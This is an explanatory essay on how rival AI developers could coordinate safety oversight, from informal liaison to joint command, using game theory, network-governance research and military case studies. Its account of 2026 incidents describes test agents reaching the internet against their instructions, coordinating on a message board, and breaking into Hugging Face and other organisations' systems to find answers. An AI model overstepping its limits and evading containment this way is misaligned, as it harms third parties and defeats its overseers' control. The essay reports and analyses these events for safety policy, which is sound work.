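# How competing AI developers can coordinate safety oversight: institutional forms from informal liaison to joint command

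## Why would competing AI developers coordinate their safety oversight?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and each oversees the safety of its own models. Safety oversight is the testing, monitoring, auditing and incident response meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, along with decisions to delay or withdraw a model. Competitors can coordinate this work in several ways, from informal liaison, in which named contacts exchange warnings, to joint command, in which a single authority directs all the participants' people and resources.

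Most oversight takes place inside the company that built the model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and describes how the company decided to launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) divides the company's safeguards into monitoring, which detects worrying behaviour; alignment, which means making models behave as intended and respond to human oversight; and security, which limits what a model can reach. All of this takes resources, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

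External evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety controls. They provide independent judgement and test scenarios that the developer would not have built. One evaluator may work for several rivals. Irregular, a security-testing company, works for Anthropic and also for Meta, as its *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* shows. Governments also test models, through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and only governments can make oversight compulsory.

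### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. To measure what they could do, it ran them with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and were supposed to have no internet access.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that could not solve their test problems traded messages on an improvised board, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for the answers. Their main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Some agents left the message board after writing that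 the break-in was unethical.

The law firm Holland & Knight puts the scale at about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that Hugging Face counted some 17,600 actions over two and a half days. The agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July. Its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI could have known sooner, because an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in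 late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what that meant. OpenAI also found that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had covered these tests.

OpenAI then paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also halted reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. These pauses are often confused with a separate decision on 7 August, when OpenAI slowed work on Astra, an upcoming model, because it could not rule out critical hacking ability. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows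 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published a week later, reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The test instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic at first judged this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as alignment problems as well. This change suggests that a company's first reading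 of its own incident is provisional, which is one argument for outside review. Both companies turned to METR, an independent evaluation organisation. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the OpenAI incident on 26 August, and Anthropic was planning a review of its own case.

Meta followed on 5 August, saying that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave the model internet access (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that the partner was again Irregular. On 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta's chief executive a letter questioning the company's containment, monitoring and process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards.

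### What a developer cannot do well alone

The simplest reason to coordinate is that a developer may not know about a flaw that a rival has already found. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the evidence lay in the company's own files for about three months. Once staff knew what to look for, they found all three cases within two days. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Shared suppliers make this problem worse, because one evaluator's mistake can affect several developers while each sees only its own part.

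Some risks also cross company boundaries, so a single developer's tests are not enough. The records of the July break-in were split between Hugging Face, which had the traces of the intrusion, and OpenAI, which had the agents' messages and written reasoning. After OpenAI published details, Anthropic could build simulations that drew on the incident and test its own models in them. A model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating tended to break out and attack simulated outside systems, while Anthropic's public models showed nothing so severe. A government tester can go further because it can compare several companies' models. The UK institute found 19 instances of attempted attacks across Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research.

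Slowing down is harder still. OpenAI said its pauses caused great cost and delay to its research. Anthropic first responded that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of August, Anthropic had disclosed that it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Neither company stopped development. Anthropic now distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety before speed, from pacing across the field, which it says requires coordination between government and industry.

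*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a theoretical model to compare laboratories that race for a prize with laboratories that follow one common rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% under racing and 4.1% under the common rule. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than nine tenths of that gap. If the race continues but every laboratory must spend a quarter of its effort on safety, the probability falls only to 53.6%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they suggest that a minimum safety budget is a poor substitute for agreement on speed.

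### Two games between two developers

A simple game-theory model has two developers, each of which can be either careful, accepting the delay of thorough testing, or fast. The table shows one developer's payoffs, in invented units, under two assumptions about how the world works.

| Outcome for one developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 | 4 |
| It is fast, its rival careful | 4 | 3 |
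| It is careful, its rival fast | 0 | 0 |
| Both are fast | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer with a careful rival earns 4 points by going fast and 3 by being careful. With a fast rival, it earns 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast earns one more point in either case, so it is the better choice however likely the rival is to be careful. Both developers therefore go fast and earn 1 each, though both would have earned 3 by being careful. Promising to be careful doesn't solve the problem, because each side gains by breaking the promise even if the other keeps it. A penalty of more than one point for going fast would make being careful the better choice, but somebody would have to detect the breach and impose the penalty.

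The assurance game changes two of the payoffs. Mutual care is now worth 4, and outrunning a careful rival is worth only 3, perhaps because a disaster would ruin both companies or because customers would desert the careless one. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, a developer expects 4p from care and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, from speed. The two are equal when p is one half. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful expects 2.4 from care and 2.2 from speed, so it should be careful. At 40%, it expects 1.6 from care and 1.8 from speed, so it should be fast. Each developer therefore needs good reason to believe that the other is being careful, which credible information can supply without any threat of punishment.

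The 50% threshold depends on the payoffs chosen. If mutual care were worth 10 instead of 4, a developer would have reason to be careful as long as it thought its rival was more than 12.5% likely to be careful too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this property to argue that checks on an agreement between states could work even if they were far from perfect, because each side needs less certainty about the other when both have more to lose from a race.

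Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, applied the same comparison to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) and used it to identify factors that favour cooperation. Trust raises p, liability law and regulation lower the reward for cutting corners, and it also helps to reduce what a careful company loses when its rival moves fast. They also observed that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma solves an assurance game, but not the reverse. An arrangement strong enough for a prisoner's dilemma will therefore work in either case, though it may be more burdensome than the problem requires.

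### Which game is it?

Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between economies as one, assuming that each side values its capability relative to its rival's, so whoever pauses alone loses ground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, and Katzke and Futerman argue that states face an assurance game, because a race towards superintelligence would threaten even the winner with war or loss of control. All three works concern rivalry between countries. Their arguments cannot be assumed to apply to companies, which can go bankrupt, be sued or be bought, and which answer to governments that can change their payoffs.

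*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at its own steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither firm would gain by leaving on its own). At moderate danger, racing and restraint are both equilibria, much as in the assurance game, and at high danger restraint is the only one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simpler two-player game with the same three ranges. Unsafe development is the only equilibrium when its risk of wiping out the developer's own gains is below about 52%, and safe development is the only one when that risk is above about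 92%.

On this view, the dispute is largely about how dangerous the technology is to the companies that build it. That helps only somewhat, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know how great the danger is, while real developers disagree about it. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

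The answer may also differ from task to task. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) classifies races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. Events in the summer of 2026 fit that division fairly well. Disclosure spread quickly from OpenAI to Anthropic to Meta, but slowing down spread less readily. Anthropic also urged other laboratories to search their records. This is weak evidence, however, because it covers only three companies in one summer, and journalists and victims were already asking questions.

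Even in a prisoner's dilemma, companies that interact repeatedly could reward each other for taking care and retaliate against those that rush, which brings the payoffs closer to those of an assurance game. Askell and colleagues warn that if progress is very rapid, the contest comes to resemble a single round and the threat of retaliation loses its force.

### Information, rules and decisions

"Coordination" often refers to three things that require very different levels of commitment from a company. Sharing information requires the least. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July did not oblige Anthropic to do anything, but Anthropic chose to search its files. In an assurance game, sharing information may be enough, provided rivals believe what they hear.

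Agreeing on rules goes further, because each developer limits its own conduct while still running its own operations. After its incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models that have reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including live monitoring and, by default, no internet access. Those terms are between a customer and its suppliers, but rivals could adopt similar ones. However, a common rule on the pace of development, such as the one Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September 2026, could count under antitrust law as an agreement to restrict output.

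Handing over decisions means that somebody outside the company can order a test, stop a training run or hold back a release. Rules do not require this, even rules with penalties, because a company that faces a fine still makes its own choice and pays if it breaks the rule. OpenAI kept these decisions during its pause in the summer of 2026. Its own staff chose what to stop, set the conditions for restarting and reviewed the halted work item by item to decide what could resume.

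## What forms lie between informal liaison and joint command?

Coordination can take six forms, from informal liaison to joint command, which differ mainly in who makes the decisions. In a liaison arrangement, named contacts exchange information and nobody has to act on it. A standing forum adds regular meetings under agreed rules on what members share, but each member still makes its own decisions. In a parallel arrangement, participants agree on common rules or plans, and each carries them out under its own authority. In a lead-participant arrangement, one participant runs the common effort on behalf of the others. A joint body is a separate organisation, with its own staff, that carries out tasks the participants delegate to it. Under joint command, a single authority can direct the participants' people and resources within an agreed scope.

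No single source contains this whole scale. Most of it comes from military doctrine, the official guidance that armed forces write for their commanders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Multinational Operations* (2019), an American manual on working with other countries' forces, describes liaison teams, coordination centres and three command structures. A parallel structure has no single commander. In a lead-nation structure, all members put their forces under one country's control. In an integrated structure, a single commander has a staff from every member country.

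The idea of a joint body comes from research on networks of organisations. In *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), Provan and Kenis distinguish networks governed by their members together, by one leading member, or by a separate administrative organisation. Their networks consist of at least three legally independent organisations without a hierarchy, so their model has no equivalent of joint command.

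NATO's main doctrine publication, *AJP-01*, ranks how closely organisations work together on six levels: coexistence, consultation, deconfliction, coordination, cooperation and coalition. At the top level, partners hand a defined part of their authority to a single body, which could be one of the partners or a new organisation. The scale does not distinguish between the two, but the difference matters to competing companies because the partner would be a rival.

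The table gives the usual terms of each form, though a particular agreement could change any of them.

| Form | Who decides | What information moves | What a participant gives up | How it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison | Each participant | Warnings and answers to questions | Staff time and some secrecy | It stops answering |
| Standing forum | Each participant | Whatever the forum's rules cover | Some choice over what to share and when | It resigns, but must still keep others' secrets |
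| Parallel arrangement | Each participant, within common rules | Plans, and evidence that members follow the rules | Freedom to act outside the rules | It withdraws, after any notice period |
| Lead participant | The lead, on common tasks | Working detail, mostly towards the lead | Control of those tasks, to a peer | It takes back its people and resources |
| Joint body | The body's staff, usually under a board of members | Confidential detail to the body, and findings back to members | Money and control of the delegated tasks | It ends its membership under the body's rules |
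| Joint command | One director, within the agreed scope | Everything the director needs to give orders | Day-to-day direction of the people and resources it assigns | It revokes the authority it transferred |

### Forms that leave decisions with each developer

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 helps show what each form could add. If OpenAI and Anthropic had kept named contacts, OpenAI could have called Anthropic on 20 July, when it connected the intrusion to its own models, and Anthropic could have started searching its records up to three days sooner. Liaison would probably have helped less in late May, when an OpenAI team first saw agents reaching the internet, because the company did not yet understand what this meant.

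A liaison contact needs enough technical knowledge to recognise an important report, and quick access to someone who can act on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect liaison teams to know their own side's capabilities and planning methods and to understand their partners' language and culture. They warn that multinational operations usually need more liaison staff than planners expect, and that liaison officers should not become substitute decision-makers.

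A standing forum could have handled the May sighting better. If its rules had required members to report every test in which a model reached a system outside its test environment, OpenAI's team would have had to report what it saw without first deciding whether it was important. Each company would still have decided for itself whether to search its records or stop its tests.

Each country in a military coordination centre sends staff who know the relevant work and stay in touch with their own headquarters. A centre often begins with practical matters such as transport, supplies and warnings, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that it can take on command activities as the force matures. A forum may therefore acquire authority that its members did not plan to give it.

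Forums also have to decide whom to admit. The Multinational Interoperability Council, which works on how countries' forces can operate together, admits only nations that can lead a coalition and will commit people and resources, according to Joint Force Quarterly (2016). It also keeps its membership small. A forum of frontier developers with similar rules would protect secrets more easily, but it would exclude companies such as Hugging Face, which held half of the evidence about the July break-in.

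In a parallel arrangement, developers would go further and limit their own conduct, for example by all adopting the containment terms that Anthropic set for its outside testers. Each company's staff would apply the rules, so no rival would need to enter its computing clusters. But developers cannot easily see whether the others comply. If they face a prisoner's dilemma, they will not follow common rules without inspection and penalties, whereas in an assurance game credible evidence of compliance may be enough.

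The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to avoid parallel structures if possible, because they usually offer the least control. That advice assumes someone could take command. For companies that will not accept orders from one another, a parallel structure may be the most demanding form available.

### Forms that hand decisions to someone else

A lead nation supplies the commander and most of the headquarters staff, and probably sets the working language and procedures. The other countries keep their units intact and fill some headquarters posts. A frontier developer could take a similar role by building and running a test range, a simulated computer network on which every developer's models attempt attacks. The others would save the cost of building their own, but the lead would learn what its rivals' models can do.

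A lead developer would also have a conflict of interest whenever its own models were at fault. If OpenAI had led a joint investigation in July 2026, it would have directed an inquiry into its own failure. Provan and Kenis expect a related problem in any network with a strong leader, where members may lose commitment as the work begins to serve the leader's needs. Armed forces sometimes rotate the lead, as the NATO-led force in Afghanistan did until February 2007. Rotation among developers would share the advantage of leading, but every company would eventually see its rivals' confidential results.

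A joint body avoids this problem because it does not compete with its members. Developers could set one up to collect confidential incident reports and warn all members without naming the company concerned. They could also let it test models before release, or even block a release. According to Provan and Kenis, such a body may be a single facilitator, or it may have a director, an office and a board on which members sit. The board decides strategy and leaves daily operations to the staff. The body is often a non-profit even when all its members are businesses, and it can also be a government agency.

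An evaluator that works for several rivals becomes a joint body only if the developers agree with one another on its tasks, its powers and what it may tell each of them. Irregular tests models for both Anthropic and Meta, but each company is a separate client with its own terms.

Joint command would put one director in charge of people and resources from several companies. During an intrusion, the director could order developers to stop particular tests, decide which servers to isolate and move engineers to the company that needs them most. The director could come from a company, a joint body or a government. American emergency services use the Incident Command System, a standard method for putting one person in charge of a response.

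Even under joint command, a participant keeps a great deal of control. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that forces in a multinational operation always answer to at least two chains of command, one national and one multinational. The US president cannot give up national command of American forces and can end their participation at any time. A company that lent its engineers to a joint director could similarly keep the right to recall them, although doing so during an emergency might cause serious harm.

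### Degrees of authority

NATO defines several degrees of authority, because saying that somebody is "in charge" doesn't specify what that person may order. The table lists four, each with a possible equivalent among AI developers. The definition of coordinating authority comes from NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), and the other three come from *AJP-01*.

| Degree | What the holder may do | Possible equivalent among developers |
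|---|---|---|
| Coordinating authority | Require participants to consult, but not to agree | A convenor calls every developer to a meeting about a newly found flaw |
| Tactical control | Direct movements in detail, usually locally, to carry out a task | An incident leader tells visiting engineers which servers to isolate |
| Operational control | Direct forces on specific missions, usually with limits on function, time or place | A director runs a pooled testing team for three months |
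| Full command | Give orders on every aspect of operations and administration | An employer directs its own staff |

A coordinator who cannot get agreement by discussion must refer the matter to a higher authority. Competing developers share no higher authority except, on some questions, their government. An agreement that gives someone coordinating authority would therefore have to name an arbiter or accept that some disputes will end in deadlock.

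Operational control is wider than tactical control, but it does not let a commander use parts of a unit separately, and it does not cover administration or supply. A developer that contributed a testing team on these terms could expect the team to stay together, and would still pay and discipline its members. NATO also defines tactical command, which lets a commander assign tasks, and operational command, which lets a commander reassign forces. Both fall between tactical control and full command.

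No NATO commander has full command of the alliance's forces, because full command exists only within each country's own services. Joint command among companies would likewise fall well short of a merger.

Participants can also attach reservations, which limit how their contributions can be used. NATO expects each country to set conditions when it transfers authority, and commanders cannot pass on more authority than they received. A developer might lend its security engineers on condition that they do not handle a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This condition protects both companies but could leave the director short of staff for the most sensitive work.

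### Unity of effort and unity of command

Unity of command means that everyone answers to one superior, who can direct them towards an agreed goal. Unity of effort requires only that they work towards a common aim. Liaison, standing forums and parallel arrangements can produce only unity of effort. A lead participant or a joint body can create unity of command over a narrow task, such as running a shared test, while the developers remain independent in everything else.

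Military doctrine generally prefers unity of command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff urge countries to seek it as far as they can, and say that a more centralised structure is better able to achieve unity of effort. NATO treats coordination as the fallback when forces cannot be placed fully under a single commander. In one paper, Joint Staff J7, a US military training and doctrine office, is less inclined to rank the two and calls unity of effort with other agencies an essential complement to unity of command.

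These manuals record professional judgement and do not compare how well each structure performed. They also assume that the participants want to complete the same mission. NATO's 2025 doctrine recognises that organisations outside the armed forces often have aims of their own. They also own many of the resources a commander needs, so the commander may have to negotiate with them. Competing developers resemble these organisations more than they resemble units of a single army.

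### Formality and authority vary separately

Formality is the extent to which an arrangement is written down, precise and binding. It is easy to confuse with authority, since a long, binding agreement looks like a large surrender of control. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, provide a way to separate the two. They describe international agreements along three dimensions, each of which can be high or low regardless of the others:

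- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties.
- **Precision** is how clearly the rule defines what they must, may or must not do.
- **Delegation** is the authority that the parties give to third parties to interpret and apply rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

"Formality" consists mostly of obligation and precision. Delegated authority is slightly broader than delegation in their sense, because it also includes one participant handing decisions to another. The table uses their classification to place five real arrangements as they stood in 2000.

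| | Little delegated authority | More delegated authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Low formality** | Group of Seven (G7) | High Commissioner on National Minorities |
| **High formality** | 1963 nuclear test ban treaty; Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property |

The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water was binding and quite precise, but it gave almost no legal authority to anyone outside the governments that signed it. The WTO agreement was just as formal and also let a tribunal interpret the rules and decide disputes. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe gave its High Commissioner the broad task of preventing conflict, under rules that were neither precise nor legally binding. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, was largely informal and delegated little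 authority.

Even a short, unwritten agreement can transfer authority. Two companies' security chiefs could agree by telephone that one of them will direct both teams until an intrusion is over. The test ban treaty never put one person in charge like this. But developers could also sign a hundred-page safety contract that gives nobody the power to stop a training run.

Abbott and colleagues observe, however, that very high delegation, such as a court's authority, almost never occurs where legal obligation is low. They describe the High Commissioner's authority, which was administrative rather than judicial, as moderate. Developers might accept informal direction for a few days, but they would probably want a contract before letting an outside body block their products.

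Agreements can also become more formal without delegating much authority. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but its language was mostly general. The Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later without delegating significant authority to implement them. Governments later added a procedure for reviewing compliance, but it did not let a third party settle disputes.

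More binding agreements aren't always more precise either. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. Early European competition law was binding but vague, and courts and officials worked out its meaning over time. AI developers could similarly choose between a voluntary testing protocol that specifies every step and a binding duty to take "reasonable care", whose meaning would be left largely to whoever interprets it.

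### Which conditions favour which form?

Provan and Kenis propose that four conditions determine which way of governing a network will work best. The first is trust, meaning a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects others to behave well. The second and third are the number of participants and how far they agree on common goals. The fourth is how much the network needs skills that serve it as a whole, such as monitoring quality, resolving conflicts or dealing with regulators.

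| Condition | Members govern together | One member leads | A separate organisation governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Widespread | Low overall, centred on the leader | Moderate |
| Participants | Few | A moderate number | A moderate number to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for network-level skills | Low | Moderate | High |

Each additional member creates more relationships to manage. A group of 4 developers has 6 pairs, a group of 8 has 28, and a group of 20 has 190. Provan and Kenis suggest that governing together works best with fewer than six to eight participants, though they do not treat this as a fixed limit.

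The four conditions favour different forms for frontier developers. There are few such developers, which favours governing together. Their need for shared skills is high if they want common tests or a secure place for incident reports, and this favours a separate organisation. They probably trust each other too little to govern together, since each would be exposing its weaknesses to rivals. They may agree that models should not break into other companies' systems, but in the summer of 2026 they agreed less on when to slow down. The model has no weights for the four conditions, so it does not determine which form the developers should choose.

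Coordination might fail if developers choose the wrong form for the task. A forum that tried to run complex joint tests could overload its members, because nobody would have the staff or skills for the work. A joint body that tried to set the pace of development could lack the agreement on goals it needs.

The evidence behind these predictions is limited. Provan and Kenis drew on earlier studies and their own observations, many of them from health and social services, and offered propositions for others to test. *Modes of network governance revisited*, by Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, reviews studies that cite Provan and Kenis's article. It finds that researchers have widely adopted the vocabulary, but concludes that the theory needs further development and testing. Provan and Kenis also note that competition can make organisations with similar purposes reluctant to share information,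 a particular concern for AI companies.

### How well does the scale hold up?

The scale's order is reasonable at its two ends, since liaison transfers no decisions and joint command transfers more than any other form. It is less reliable in the middle, especially between a lead participant and a joint body. A joint body has less authority than a lead participant that directs everyone's tests if it only keeps a library of incident reports, but more if it can block a release. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise find that a lead nation's control varies widely with the mission and the terms of command.

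Trust complicates the order further. In Provan and Kenis's model, a network run by a lead organisation needs less trust among its members than one run by a separate organisation, because each member deals mainly with the leader. Members of a network run by a separate organisation must cooperate to supervise it. Among competitors the reverse could easily be true, since they may find it easier to trust a neutral body than a rival. Provan and Kenis did not build their model around companies that compete as directly as frontier developers do.

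The amount of information developers share does not increase steadily along the scale either. Two friendly liaison contacts may tell each other more than the members of a parallel arrangement, who may exchange only a yearly statement of compliance. A developer could therefore accept common rules and still not learn of a flaw that a rival recently discovered.

Arrangements often combine several forms. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States led the non-Arab forces and Saudi Arabia led the Arab ones, with a coordination centre between them. Developers could similarly use liaison for urgent warnings, a parallel arrangement for containment rules and a joint body for testing. It makes sense to classify each task separately, because a single form may not usefully describe a whole organisation. For example, an organisation with its own staff, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that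 several developers founded in 2023, can also host meetings at which members only exchange information.

A form closer to joint command is not necessarily better. Provan and Kenis argue that no way of governing a network is best in all circumstances, and Abbott and colleagues take the same view of legal formality. Shared governance includes every member and adapts easily, but it takes up members' time and can exhaust them. A network run by a lead organisation is more efficient and more credible to outsiders, but its members are somewhat less committed. A separate governing organisation tries to balance these demands, but members may come to see it as bureaucratic.

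Returning to a looser form may also be hard. Provan and Kenis expect networks that govern themselves jointly to shift to a leader or a separate organisation much more often than the reverse, and networks run by a separate organisation to be the least likely to change form. If they are right, developers that are unsure how much authority to delegate have a reason to start with less or to write an end date into the agreement.

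## How have states coordinated their forces, and what did each form achieve?

States have used most of these forms to coordinate their armed forces. Five cases range from a voluntary meeting to joint command: the Western Front in the First World War, the Gulf War of 1990–91, the naval campaign against Somali pirates from 2008, NATO's entry into Kosovo in 1999, and the war in Afghanistan.

Cases like these can show how an arrangement worked and where it broke down, but not how often each form succeeds, because they are famous examples rather than a random sample and because governments usually choose a form to suit a problem they already have. A study in Military Strategy Magazine covered a larger sample of 492 major battles between 1900 and 2003. Coalitions won almost 54% of theirs, while armies fighting alone won 45%. Likely winners may attract more partners, which would explain some of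 the gap. The figures also do not show whether a joint commander does better than a coordination centre, because they only compare armies with and without partners.

### The Western Front, 1914–18

For the first three years of the First World War, Britain and France relied on liaison and occasional conferences. Agnew, in *Coalition Warfare* (1971), describes allies with no shared headquarters, no planning agency and no formal machinery for exchanging intelligence. They tried a single commander once, in 1917, when the British War Cabinet secretly placed Sir Douglas Haig, its commander in France, under the French general Robert Nivelle for one offensive. Haig and officers on Nivelle's own staff disagreed with the plan. The attack failed disastrously and set off a mutiny in the French army, so unity of command did not protect the allies from a bad plan.

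The Allies created the Supreme War Council as a standing forum in November 1917, after a German and Austrian breakthrough in Italy. The prime ministers planned to meet every month, each with a permanent military adviser. The council could recommend plans, but the commanders still answered to their own governments. *Supreme War Council* (Greenhalgh, 2016) identifies the council's most significant achievement as control of Allied shipping, which carried food and raw materials as well as army supplies.

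The council had less success when it asked generals for troops. Early in 1918, it planned a shared reserve of 30 divisions under a committee chaired by the French general Ferdinand Foch. Haig declined to contribute any. He and Philippe Pétain, the French commander, preferred a private agreement to help each other if either was attacked.

Germany attacked on 21 March and shattered the British Fifth Army. Within days, Pétain told Haig that if the Germans kept pressing, French troops would withdraw to the south-west to cover Paris, leaving a gap between the two armies. Haig, who had blocked the shared reserve less than four weeks earlier, now telegraphed London to ask for a supreme commander who could overrule Pétain.

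On 26 March, at Doullens in northern France, British and French leaders asked Foch to coordinate the Allied armies on the Western Front. Lord Milner, a British minister, signed for Britain without written authority, but London approved his decision at once. In his memorandum on the conference, Milner wrote that Foch wanted both governments' express authority to get the most cooperation out of Haig and Pétain, and did not want to command anything. The memorandum is in Bean's *Diaries, AWM38 3DRL 606/251/1*, the papers of an Australian war historian.

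Milner's memorandum also gives reason to doubt that the appointment alone saved the front. On the day before the conference, Pétain already had six divisions in the fight to support the British and was moving up nine more. Foch thought France should take greater risks elsewhere to send still more, and faster. French help was therefore already coming, and his appointment affected its amount and speed.

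The governments enlarged Foch's role eight days later, at Beauvais. The agreement, reproduced in *Ferdinand Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander, 3 April 1918*, gave him the "strategic direction of military operations". The British, French and American commanders kept full tactical direction of their armies, and each could appeal to his government if he thought Foch's instructions endangered his army. In May, Foch became Commander-in-Chief of the Allied Armies in France. Italy never accepted him as a commander and treated him as a coordinator.

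Foch worked mainly by persuasion. *Foch's Style of Supreme Command* (Grieco, 2023) describes him visiting commanders in person and comparing himself to the leader of an orchestra. Greenhalgh notes that Foch left no series of orders to Allied commanders, and that his written directives were generalities. But his position let him weigh the needs of one part of the front against those of another. When Germany attacked in Flanders in April, Haig asked for more reserves. Foch sent what he thought was absolutely necessary and held the rest back in case of an attack elsewhere.

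The Allies won in November, and Agnew gives unified command part of the credit. He also calls it "not a panacea" and points to the arrival of American troops, British control of the sea and German mistakes. He speculates that the Allies might have cut their casualties by a quarter if they had unified a year earlier. But a supreme commander in 1917 could have been someone like Nivelle, whose offensive took place that year.

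The Allies' agreement on command "barely survived the Armistice" (Greenhalgh, 2011, *Commemorating the Victor*). During the peace negotiations, Foch refused an order to summon the German delegates, and President Wilson said he would not want American troops under a general who disobeyed his own government. The Allies abolished their shipping council in April 1919.

### The Gulf War, 1990–91

The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait had two parallel groups, each led by one country. General Norman Schwarzkopf of the United States commanded the Western group, and Prince Khalid bin Sultan of Saudi Arabia commanded the Arab and Islamic one. A coordination centre passed information between them and helped fit their plans together, but had no authority to command either group.

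The structure let Arab governments fight another Arab state beside American troops without placing their own soldiers under an American general, and it let the Saudi government keep a leading role in a war fought from its territory. Its weakness was that the two commanders had to settle any disagreement between themselves or refer it to their governments.

The coalition defeated Iraq seven months after the invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990, according to *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War*, the Pentagon's official report to Congress. The victory is weak evidence for parallel command because the two headquarters never had to cope with a long campaign or a serious defeat. The coalition was far stronger than Iraq, had months to prepare, and finished the ground war in about 100 hours.

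### Counter-piracy off Somalia, from 2008

By the end of 2008, three naval groups were hunting pirates off Somalia: one from NATO, one from the European Union, and the American-led Combined Maritime Forces. In December they set up a standing forum, the Shared Awareness and Deconfliction (SHADE) meetings. EU NAVFOR, the European Union's naval force, describes SHADE as a voluntary group for sharing good practice, holding informal discussions and keeping navies out of each other's way.

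It was easy to join because participation was voluntary. China, India, Japan and Russia soon took part, though their ships operated under their own national orders. Twenty-six nations attended the September 2009 meeting in Bahrain, and shipping companies also came to the meetings. RUSI's *Coordinating and Deconflicting Naval Operations in the Western Indian Ocean* explains that the founders had wanted to coordinate a protected shipping corridor through the Gulf of Aden and the convoys that used it.

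The participating navies worked in different ways. According to The Diplomat's *China and the International Antipiracy Effort* (2013), China, India, Japan and Russia generally preferred to escort groups of merchant ships along their route, while other navies patrolled assigned zones. The article describes the zone system as an important aid to coordination among the navies that used it, but SHADE could not require any navy to adopt it.

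Somali piracy eventually collapsed. The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from ships, counted 111 attacks by Somali pirates in 2008, roughly 220 in each of the next two years, and 237 in 2011. The number then fell to 75 in 2012 and 15 in 2013. In *Attending SHADE*, Bueger considers the coordination one of the key factors in the decline.

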